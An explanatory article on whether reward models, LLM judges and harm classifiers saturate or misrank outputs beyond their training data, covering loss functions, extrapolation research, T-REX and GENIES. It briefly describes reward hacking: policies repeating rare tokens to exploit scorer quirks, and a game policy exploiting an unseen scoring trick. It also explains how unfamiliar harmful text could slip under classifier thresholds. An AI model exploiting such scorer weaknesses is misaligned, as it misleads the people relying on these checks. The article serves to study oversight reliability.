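# Do learned reward models and harm classifiers saturate on outputs more extreme than their training data?

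## What do these models score, and what counts as saturation?

Reward models, large language model (LLM) judges and harm classifiers are machine-learning models that score the output of other AI systems. Developers rely on them because LLMs write far more text than people could read and grade. A reward model rates the quality of a response with a number. An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. A harm classifier, also called a guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe, usually with a probability.

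All of these scorers learned from a limited set of examples, and AI systems may well produce outputs that are better than the best answer in that set or more harmful than its most harmful text. On such outputs, a score might keep rising correctly, rise for the wrong reasons, or saturate. *Saturation* means that the score stops changing, or nearly stops, while the true quality or harm keeps rising.

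### Reward models

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people have chosen the response they prefer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, describes a typical case. Its developers took an open language model with 72 billion parameters, added a final layer that outputs one number, and trained it on such pairs. They use the number as a proxy for quality.

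To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the technique, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88 and a gap of 4 about 0.98, beyond which the probability can rise only slightly. The input to the sigmoid is called a logit. It is the logarithm of the odds, so it has no upper or lower limit, and adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Training adjusts the model's scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. *From Approximation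 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

Only the difference between scores matters, because adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another reward. Roitman (2026) warns practitioners in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that the absolute value has no probabilistic meaning of its own. The format also sets no upper limit, so a reward model could in principle give an answer unlike any in its training data a higher score than it has given before. Whether it does so must be tested experimentally.

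Annotators sometimes record how much better one response is than the other, but according to Lambert, developers usually discard this and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Meta included the size of the preference as a margin in the training loss for Llama 2's reward models, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Most reward models therefore learn from their labels which response is preferred, but have to infer by how much.

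Developers mainly use the score to train another language model, the *policy*. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the policy's objective as maximising expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, sample many answers to a question and keep the one with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N.

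### LLM judges

An LLM judge may need no training beyond what made it a language model, though some teams train judges specially for the work. Someone gives the judge instructions, a question, and one or more answers, and asks for a verdict. In MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark, the judge is told to give a short explanation and then a letter, A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. Researchers use judges mostly to compare models on benchmarks, but also to produce preference data in place of human annotators.

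*Pointwise* scoring grades each output alone, and *joint* scoring grades several together. A pointwise judge needs a scale, and the choice of scale affects its grades. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, criteria and judge fixed and changed only the range of numbers the judge could use. They tried thirteen ranges and converted every result to a 0–100 scale. After conversion, 14.2% of individual grades differed by more than 10 points from those given on a reference scale of 0 to 5. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, GPT-5-mini's grades for its own answers averaged 97.4 after conversion when it scored from 0 to 5, and 89.9 when it scored from 0.74 to 1.48.

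With an average of 97.4, the next model could gain only 2.6 points, however much better its answers were. This limit comes from the top of the scale and doesn't show how the judge scores answers better than any it learned from. When a judge works from instructions alone, it is hard even to tell which answers those are, because nobody has graded the text used to train the underlying language model.

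### Harm classifiers

Harm classifiers learn from labelled texts. The Qwen team trained its guard model on more than 1.19 million samples, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Some were human-annotated and some synthetic, and several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled ones.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) notes that guard models commonly output a single verdict word. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) shows how to turn that verdict into a probability by dividing the model's next-word probability for each possible verdict by the sum for all of them. If "unsafe" has 0.60 and "safe" has 0.20, the probability of harm is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. Other classifiers pass a logit through a sigmoid instead of generating a word.

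A system that blocks text then compares the probability with a threshold. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which covers prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt for review if the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and lets everything else through. The Qwen team has a version of its classifier that checks text while the language model is still writing, so that a system can intervene mid-response. The team also used its classifier as a feedback signal for training a policy, so the harm classifier served as a reward model.

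These probabilities measure how likely a text is to count as harmful at all, not *severity*, meaning how bad the harm is. This is also true of Qwen3Guard, although it has a middle label, "controversial", and the team describes its labels as severity levels. "Controversial" is defined as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. To create the label, the team trained a stricter and a looser classifier and marked the texts on which the two disagreed, so it reflects uncertainty about where harmful content begins. Clearly harmful texts all get the same label, "unsafe", however severe the harm.

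### Two senses of "beyond the training data"

The *training range* is the span of true quality or harm in the examples a scorer learned from, and an *extreme output* is one whose true value lies outside that range. An output of ordinary quality can also fall outside the training data if it uses a dialect, layout or subject that the examples lacked. Both cases are types of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it trained on.

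The same ambiguity arises in materials science. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) note that "extrapolation" in their field can mean predicting for a new kind of material, as when a model trained on metals predicts ceramics, or predicting a more extreme property value, such as a stiffness higher than any the model has seen. They add that tests on new kinds of material often turn out to be interpolation, because the new materials still lie among the old ones in the model's internal representation. A test labelled "out of distribution" can therefore contain no extreme values. When they held out the 5% of items with the highest values, the conventional models they compared did well inside the training range but rarely predicted anything above it.

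*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often extreme outputs can come from ordinary inputs. It uses tables in which a short program computes an answer from each row's inputs, and it holds out the rows with the largest answers. In the main set of tables, 96.2% of the held-out answers were larger than every answer in training, yet 82.3% of the held-out rows had all their main inputs within the training range. TabPFN v2.5, the best of the nine standard prediction methods tested, gave the exact answer for 39.5% of rows in a random split but only 7.8% of the rows with the largest answers. These results are for models that predict numbers in tables, so they aren't direct evidence about models that score text, but a mathematical proof could easily combine familiar notation and steps into a better argument than any in the training data.

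*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case by testing reward models on 28 transformations of the input, including paraphrases that keep the meaning the same. A paraphrase of a middling answer is still middling, so if its score jumps, the change in wording caused the jump. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) separates two kinds of unfamiliarity, new wording and new subject areas. It compares ordinary reward models with *implicit* ones, which compute a reward from the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. The implicit models did worse than the ordinary ones on new wording and about as well or better on new subject areas. Neither test involves answers better than those in training.

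### Four ways for a score to go wrong

The table uses invented numbers. Suppose a scorer learned from answers with true quality between 2 and 8, and a perfect scorer would return the true value. Each of the last four columns shows a different faulty scorer.

| Output | True quality | Hard cap at 10 | Compression | Reversed ranking | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer in an unfamiliar form | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
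| Ordinary answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best answer in the training data | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 12 | 10 | 8.8 | 9 | 12 |
| More extreme answer | 16 | 10 | 9.6 | 7 | 16 |

A *hard cap* is a maximum score fixed by the output format, such as 10 out of 10 or a probability of 1. Saturation is complete at the cap, so two extreme answers that reach it get the same score even if one is more extreme. A quick check for this is the *saturation rate*, the share of outputs that receive the maximum score. Scores do not always cluster near a cap, however. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several LLM judges graded the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two judges from the Qwen family clustered their scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. The clustering alone is not evidence that the solutions were extreme, since a lenient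 judge would also score mediocre work near 10.

Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, they can hide differences between the logits they are calculated from. Logits of 5 and 10 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, which look almost the same. Anyone with access to the logits can recover the difference, though it may reflect only the model's confidence.

*Compression* is milder than saturation. The score still rises with the true value, but by too little. In saturation, it stops rising. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that automated judges using a rubric graded work too low, and by a wider margin when the work was of a higher level. The average grade from Google's Gemini was 0.59 levels too low in the lowest band and 1.09 too low in the highest. For Jev Choice, a fast model that selects a grade without writing any text, the average was 1.02 levels too low in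 the lowest band and 1.63 too low in the highest. All of this work fell within the rubric's scale, so the results don't show what happens beyond it.

Compressed scores can still rank answers perfectly. Every answer in the compression column is in the right order, so anyone using the scores to pick the best one would choose correctly. But the gaps between scores are too small. The true values of the two extreme answers differ by 4 points and their scores by only 0.8, which lowers the preference given by the Bradley–Terry formula from 98% to 69%. The standard test of a reward model, its *accuracy*, would miss this because it counts only how many pairs the model ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still improve a policy arbitrarily slowly if it scores the policy's likely outputs too close together. Developers could multiply the scores back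 up if every gap shrank by the same factor, but no single multiplier can correct a scale that is accurate up to 8 and compressed above it.

Compression also makes it easier for noise to change the order of the scores. If a judge's grades vary by half a point between runs, outputs graded 8.8 and 9.6 will sometimes swap places. The ranking is *lost* when the order of extreme outputs becomes no better than chance, and *reversed* when the better output reliably gets the lower score, as in the fifth column. Reversal does more damage in training because it trains the policy to avoid its best outputs.

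*Overestimation* is an undeservedly high score for an unfamiliar output. It looks like the opposite of saturation because the scores keep rising. Lambert gives the example of policies that learn to repeat rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because the reward model has a quirk that scores them highly, and describes the usual pattern in training, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that a scorer works outside its training range, and someone has to measure the true value separately.

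The difference between detecting and ranking is starker for harm classifiers, because blocking requires no ranking. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a cautious threshold, set at the lowest score that any known harmful example received. The classifier then catches every known harmful example, however it ranks them. Suppose a classifier gives 0.99 to a crude threat, 0.98 to a workable plan for a mass poisoning and 0.97 to instructions for making a street drug. It blocks all three, as intended, but if the blocked texts are sorted by score so that a human reviewer sees the worst first, the crude threat appears above the poisoning plan.

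## Why would a learned score level off beyond its training data?

Scores can level off because of the output format, the loss function, the labels or the type of model. Neural networks also have general tendencies on unfamiliar inputs, but the experimental findings seem to conflict. Predictions drift back to a constant in some experiments and continue in a straight line in others.

### The output format

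High logits all give almost the same probability because the sigmoid flattens as it approaches 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. The slope falls from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to 0.0066 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10.

A text with a higher logit still has a higher probability, but rounding can hide the difference. Many LLMs use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has no value between about 0.996 and 1. A program that stores probabilities in this format rounds them to exactly 1 when the logit is above about 6.2. Rounding to two decimal places does the same above about 5.3. Developers who have access to the logits can avoid both problems by using them instead.

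The upper limit on an LLM judge's score is harder to remove when it grades out of 10. A developer can average the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. This distinguishes a 10 given with high probability from one given with lower probability, but the average still cannot exceed 10.

### The loss function

The *loss* is the number that training reduces. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the loss on one pair is −log σ(d), where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Each training step changes the model in proportion to the *gradient*, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive it as:

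gradient of the loss = (σ(d) − 1) × gradient of d

The first factor has size 1 − σ(d) = σ(−d). It weights the pair and shrinks quickly as the gap between the scores grows.

| Gap d | Probability of the observed choice | Weight σ(−d) | Training steps to reach this gap (gap of 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 21 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1,100 |

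The last column shows a simplified calculation for a single pair, in which each step widens the gap in proportion to the weight. The gap never stops growing, but once it reaches 8, the pair has almost no further effect on the model.

Roitman calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly or can barely separate. The model learns a ranking efficiently this way, but it learns poorly how much better one answer is than another. Suppose annotators always prefer both a good answer and a brilliant answer to the same bad one. Widening either score gap always lowers the loss a little, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The final gaps then depend largely on when training stopped, and the brilliant answer may score barely higher than the good one.

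Direct comparisons between good and brilliant answers could correct this, but they may have little influence either. A typical reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its *representation* h, and then computes the score as w·h + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Xie and colleagues show that the gradient for w depends on both the gap between the two answers' scores and the distance between their representations. If the model represents the answers almost identically, the update to w is weak even when the model ranks them wrongly.

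They checked this on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. Among pairs with nearly the same gap in scores, the gradient was larger when the two answers' representations were further apart. Reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single decisive error, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. When they rescaled the loss to offset this effect, performance on the reasoning category improved by more than 5%. RewardBench doesn't test answers better than those in training, so the gain is evidence that the reward model makes finer distinctions within the range it was trained on.

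*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, learned scores converge on the true reward plus a constant. However, the bound on the error has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. That product is 0.20 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.0003 for a gap of 8, so the bound is hundreds of times looser for the wider gap. The paper therefore advises comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

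Developers can change the loss to strengthen or weaken the effect. Meta's loss for Llama 2 replaces the gap d with d − m, where the margin m is larger when annotators reported a stronger preference. For a pair with a gap of 4, a margin of 3 raises the weight from 0.018 to 0.27, so the pair keeps influencing the model. *Label smoothing* strengthens the effect by training the model towards a softer target, such as a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The loss for such a pair is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so training narrows any wider gap.

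If a brilliant answer has more of the features that separated good answers from bad ones in training, its score, w·h, can still rise above any the model has given before. The vanishing gradient means only that the training data provides little information about how far the score should rise.

### The labels

This problem is worse for a harm classifier trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Its usual loss for an unsafe text is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of "unsafe". This loss has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry loss, with the logit in place of the gap. Training therefore raises the logits of a crude threat and a plan for a mass poisoning by the same rule, with a push that shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. The plan gets the higher logit only if it has more of the features that distinguish unsafe texts in general, and a crude threat full of violent words could easily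 have more of them.

A learned score can also level off because human rating scales have a maximum. Most reward models learn from pairs, but *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that developers can also train them on annotations of individual responses, for example for toxicity or factuality. If annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, they have to give a 5 to both an excellent answer and an even better one. A model that learns to predict these ratings will level off at 5. This is correct by the standard of its labels, because the saturation begins inside the training data.

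Pairwise labels set no maximum score, because an annotator can always prefer a new answer to the previous best. But the annotator has to be able to tell which answer is better. If people choose between a correct proof and a subtly flawed one no better than chance, the Bradley–Terry score gap that best fits their choices is 0, and the model learns to score the two equally. A larger model or a different loss would not fix this, because the labels don't contain the information needed to tell the proofs apart.

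### The type of model

Some models cannot predict values far outside the range of their training labels. Lee, Hattrick-Simpers and colleagues (2024) needed to avoid such models in *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* because they were looking for materials that become superconducting above 250 kelvin, the highest temperature in their data.

To choose a method, they set up a toy problem with the rule y = 2x plus some random noise. The training examples had low values of x and y, and the test examples had higher ones. They compared three methods:

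- *Ridge regression* multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, with a penalty on large weights. It predicted higher values of y for higher values of x, including values above the training maximum.
- *XGBoost* adds up the predictions of many decision trees. It fitted the training data better than ridge regression, but none of its test predictions exceeded the highest y in training.
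- *Kernel ridge regression*, with a kernel that relies on nearby training examples, also fitted the training data better and also never exceeded the training maximum.

The result for XGBoost follows from how decision trees work. A tree tests conditions such as "x is greater than 7" and returns a fixed number for each combination of results. Every x above the highest threshold gives the same results, and so the same number. A sum of many trees is also flat beyond all their thresholds, so the score saturates completely. This is consistent with the materials-science finding that conventional models rarely predicted values above their training range.

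A model that can predict values above its training range may still predict them inaccurately. When Lee and colleagues changed the rule to y = 0.2(x − 5)², ridge regression still predicted values above the training maximum, but the predictions were poor. In the superconductor data, their ridge-based method accurately predicted 250 kelvin for the most extreme material, LaH₁₀, without having trained on it. The next-highest value in the data was 203 kelvin, so the method succeeded beyond its training range, but only for one material. It also predicted 316 kelvin for LiCuF₄, but Lee and colleagues knew of no superconductivity experiments on that material.

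Statisticians sometimes choose a plateau deliberately. Buriticá and Engelke (2024) report in *Progression* that models of insurance losses and fire risk often assume a constant prediction above the largest training observation. The usual guarantees for flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks do not hold there, so any other choice needs an extra assumption. Buriticá and Engelke's method transforms the data, assumes that the relationship then becomes roughly linear near the edge of the training range, and extends that line outwards.

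A reward model's last step, w·h + b, is linear, as in ridge regression, so it doesn't force the score to level off. Whether the score levels off depends on h, the neural network's representation of an unfamiliar answer.

### Reversion to a constant

The main evidence that neural networks level off comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023). They hypothesise that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions approach the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the model had to ignore its input. This is the average training label for a model trained to minimise squared error, and the share of each label in the training data for a classifier.

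They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The shifts included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The *OOD score* (for "out of distribution") is the average probability this model gave that a test input was new. A score of 0.5 means the model could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. As the OOD score rose, the original network's predictions moved closer to the optimal constant, across three loss functions and two kinds of network.

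In one of their examples, a network was given an image and predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes, which was +1 for the right class and −4 for a wrong one. A blind guess is right one time in ten, so the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5.

Kang and colleagues propose that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller internal representations. Each layer of a network multiplies the representation by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant, called a bias. After training, the matrices respond strongly only to the few directions that training inputs tend to use. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so the multiplication gives a smaller result, and the input's signal fades over many layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases. Kang and colleagues calculated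 what the biases alone would produce and found that it was close to the optimal constant.

They found the shrinkage in small networks for digits and objects and in a larger one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also proved a version of it for deep networks in a simplified two-class setting. The proof suggests that only a narrow band of unfamiliar inputs can produce a large output in such networks.

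The pattern had exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant, even though the images had become less familiar. The altered images produced larger representations, possibly because the alterations lined up with the network's weights. A model that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted toward the constant as expected when the faces were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise. They suspect the model had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

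None of the experiments tests true values beyond the training range, which is a large gap for the question of extreme outputs. They assume that the true labels have much the same distribution in the familiar and unfamiliar data, and the distance measure is informative only in that case. Blurring a photo of a face, for example, does not change the person's age. The experiments therefore show what happens to ordinary cases in an unfamiliar form. The evidence on text, which comes from Amazon reviews, is weaker still. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have favoured predictions near the constant.

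*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) later tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, an open large language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before any further training. They then trained the model as a simple reward model to predict 1 for a correct answer to a factual question and 0 for an incorrect one.

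They built two training sets. In both, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first set and all incorrect in the second. On new unfamiliar questions, the predictions of the model trained on the first set moved towards 1, and those of the model trained on the second moved towards 0. The constant therefore depended on the unfamiliar training examples, not on the average over all the examples.

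These experiments also concern unfamiliar facts, not exceptional quality. If the result carries over, answers too advanced for the scorer would get the typical score of the training examples it also could not interpret. A correct solution to a harder problem would then score low if those examples were mostly failed attempts at hard problems, and confident nonsense would score high if they were mostly expert work.

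### What reversion would mean for a reward model

Neither study tested the Bradley–Terry loss, so what reversion would look like under it has to be inferred from the formula. If a reward model gives every response the same score, each gap is 0, each predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 = log 2, about 0.69, whether that score is −50, 0 or 50. The optimal constant solution is therefore not unique, so the reversion hypothesis predicts that the scores will flatten but not at what value.

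*Helping or Herding?* points out that the constant added to a reward model's scores can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. By contrast, according to *Poolwise* (2026), a loss that compares scores with ratings penalises any shift away from the average rating for the prompt. If a rating-based model reverted, it would therefore revert to a definite value, its average training label.

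The last layer of a Bradley–Terry model computes the score w·h + b. The constant b cancels when the model subtracts one response's score from the other's. The loss therefore doesn't affect b, which keeps its initial value unless another part of the training procedure changes it. If h shrank to zero on an unfamiliar response, the score would be b, which the preference data did not determine.

Some developers add a term to the loss that makes zero the best constant. *Helping or Herding?* penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which draws them towards opposite sides of zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains several scoring layers and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. It adds a term that centres the rewards on zero so that the layers don't drift apart.

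Zero then lies in the middle of the training scores, so reverting to it is worse than a plateau at the top. An outstanding answer in an unfamiliar style could score the same as an average one, below answers that are merely good. As answers became both better and less familiar, their scores might rise, peak and then decline, which would reverse the ranking past the peak.

Under the 2023 hypothesis, a harm classifier's probability of harm for a very unfamiliar text would approach the share of unsafe texts in its training data. If that share were 40%, the probability would approach 0.40. Under BanglaVeilGuard's thresholds, a text with probabilities of 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.60 for "safe" would pass without review, even if it were harmful.

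### Linear extrapolation

By contrast, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the predictions of some networks soon follow a straight line outside the training data. The paper studied *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each layer feeds into the next, with an activation function called ReLU. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network's output is made of linear pieces joined at their edges. Outside the training data there are soon no more joints, so the prediction stays on one piece.

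The networks' predictions become nearly linear close to the edge of the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range matched them almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be exact). For two-layer networks of unlimited width trained with squared error, there is also a proof that the slope settles to a constant as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. Experiments with other depths, widths and training settings gave the same pattern.

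Extrapolating in a straight line is correct only if the true relationship is also straight. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they did well on linear functions when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range were much larger when the training data held one input fixed or included only negative values for some inputs. Xu and colleagues connect this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in a set of photographs, the data lacks some combinations of animal and background, so the network has no basis for predicting what happens when the two vary separately.

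Networks with activation functions other than ReLU extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, where y reaches 9. A ReLU network that continued at the curve's slope at x = 3 would predict about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. This is compression, because the prediction keeps rising but too slowly. A network with sigmoid activations saturated, levelling off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both plateaus are well above 9, so saturation need not begin at the highest training label.

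They also tried GELU, an activation function common in language models, and the predictions kept rising in both directions. GELU is flat for large negative inputs and almost linear for large positive ones, but different units produced the rise in each direction. At x = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, against a true value of 40,000.

### What decides between a plateau and a straight line

One important factor is normalisation, which most language models use. *Layer normalisation* rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread, so a very large signal leaves the layer no larger than a moderate one. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer normalisation step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the network's expected predictions bounded, however far the input is from the training data.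 Without that step, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit.

They confirmed the difference in small networks trained on sinusoidal, linear and quadratic functions. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off, even when the true function was a straight line. They also trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. R² on the larger proteins was 0.50 with normalisation, 0.31 without it and 0.27 for XGBoost. Levelling off can therefore be the safer error when the true trend is unknown. The test proteins were larger than those in training, but the property the networks predicted was not necessarily more extreme.

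A bounded score can still exceed the training maximum. The limit in the proof grows with the number of training examples, and Ziomek and colleagues note that it may be loose in ordinary cases. They also show that the guarantee depends on how the network is trained, because a network with layer normalisation can fit its training data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large predictions elsewhere.

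Rocha and colleagues argue that the results on reversion and linear growth are both correct under their own conditions. Predictions tend to level off when the output is a probability, when the network uses normalisation, or when inputs have very many dimensions and an unfamiliar input produces little signal. Predictions tend to keep growing when the output has no limit, the network has no normalisation and the input has few dimensions. Rocha and colleagues consider levelling off more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number than an absurdly high one.

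Reward models built on LLMs fall between the two. Their output has no fixed limit, but normalisation inside the network can limit the score. Llama models, for example, normalise the representation h just before the final layer, which limits its length. The score w·h + b is therefore highest when h points in the same direction as w. In a space of thousands of dimensions, w and h are probably far from parallel, so ordinary scores may lie well below that maximum.

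The linear results are also hard to apply to text. Xu and colleagues move an input number ever further from the origin, whereas a better proof is a different arrangement of familiar words and symbols. Its score can keep rising past the training range if the network represents the improvement as more of something it already uses, but flattens if the improvement lies in directions to which the network barely responds. Even a rising score may be tracking the wrong feature, as when speckled noise raised the age model's estimates for faces. Similarly, a reward model that had learned to associate length with quality could keep raising its scores as answers grew longer, whether or not they improved.

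## Can reward models rank answers better than those they learned from?

In theory, a reward model's score could either level off or keep rising on answers better than any in its training data. The direct test is to train a model only on weak examples and then have it score stronger ones. In simulated robotics and video games, models trained this way have often ranked the stronger examples correctly. In the closest experiment on language, however, the reward model usually preferred the worse of two good answers.

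### Robots and video games

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation). This method learns from *demonstrations* (recordings of attempts at a task) ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each moment of a recording a reward, and training adjusts the network so that higher-ranked recordings get higher total rewards. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry loss that developers use for language reward models, with a clip's total reward in place of a response's score.

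In the first experiments, three simulated robots had to run forward as fast as possible without falling. For each robot, Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, saved copies as it improved, and recorded an attempt by each copy. They then trained the reward network on only the worst recordings, as few as nine for two of the robots. They compared the network's predicted total reward with the true total for a wide range of recordings, some much better than any the network had trained on.

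For the robots HalfCheetah and Hopper, the predicted totals kept rising with the true totals beyond the range of the demonstrations. Policies trained on the learned reward also ran farther than the best demonstration, at all three levels of demonstration quality tested. The predicted and true totals matched less closely for the third robot, Ant, and one of its two policies did worse than the demonstrations.

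Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight Atari games, with 12 recordings of each. The network saw the screen with the score and number of lives hidden. The third column of the table gives the best average score from three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | Policy trained on the learned reward | Match between predicted and true totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Accurate |
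| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Weak |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Weak |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Weak |

In Pong, all the demonstrations were losses, and the network learned to prefer longer games, which did not lead to clear wins. In Q*bert, the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration even though the reward predictions were poor. The policy had found a repeatable way to earn points by making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, which never happened in the demonstrations. A successful policy therefore doesn't prove that the reward extrapolated correctly, and comparing predicted and true totals gives better evidence.

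### Why language may be harder

T-REX adds up rewards over time, whereas a language reward model gives one score to a whole response. In Breakout, a player can double a record score by doing familiar things for longer, so the total can go far beyond the training range even if the network never gives any single moment an unusually high reward. A proof doesn't get better just by containing more good sentences. Brown and colleagues capped the reward for each moment of an Atari game at 1 by passing it through a sigmoid, and most of the policies still outscored the demonstrations. The output of a sigmoid is also always positive, so a policy could earn more just by surviving longer, which is a good strategy in many games.

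The robots' task is also simple in that faster is better at every speed, so a network that continues the trend in a straight line will be roughly right. The robot experiments used ReLU networks, which Xu and colleagues found tend to extrapolate this way. In language, the qualities that make an answer brilliant rather than good may differ from those that make it good rather than bad. For example, counting factual errors separates weak essays from decent ones, but it can't separate two essays that contain none.

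The training procedure also helped the network. In every game except Enduro, the clip from the better recording started no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. This encouraged the network to give higher rewards as a game progressed. An equally reliable hint for text would be hard to find.

The main experiments also used the true ranking of the demonstrations. When online workers ranked the Atari recordings by watching videos, their choices matched the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs. With these rankings, the policies outperformed the demonstrations in five of the eight games, compared with seven with the true ranking. T-REX can therefore tolerate some wrong labels. But people may make more mistakes when comparing expert-level answers than when comparing game recordings, and those mistakes may be concentrated among the best answers.

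### The closest test on language

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested language reward models on 69 distribution shifts in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. In three of these, the reward model trains on pairs of poor responses and is then tested on picking the better response from higher-quality pairs. In the code version, the preferred programs in training have one bug and the rejected ones have at least four. The other two use the existing preference datasets Alpaca and SHP. Clymer and colleagues designed these tests as an analogy for reward models that learn from answers people can judge and then must score answers people can't.

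They published detailed results for the Alpaca version, using a reward model built on LLaMA-30B, an open language model with about 30 billion parameters. They compared it with a baseline that needs no preference data and always picks the response that the original language model finds more predictable. Their measure is:

(accuracy − baseline accuracy) / attainable accuracy

The attainable accuracy is the best accuracy a reward model could reach by training on the same kind of answers as in the test. By this measure, the reward model scored 0.09, while random guessing scored 0.38. Since random guessing is right half the time, the reward model's accuracy was 0.5 − 0.29 × the attainable accuracy. The attainable accuracy was close to 1 for most shifts. If it was 0.9 for this one, the reward model picked the better answer only 24% of the time.

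Here the reward model usually ranked the worse answer higher, possibly because it gives predictable text higher scores. On the same assumption, the baseline, which picks the more predictable answer, was right only 16% of the time, so the better answer was usually the less predictable one. Across all 69 shifts, the reward model agreed with the baseline on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%.

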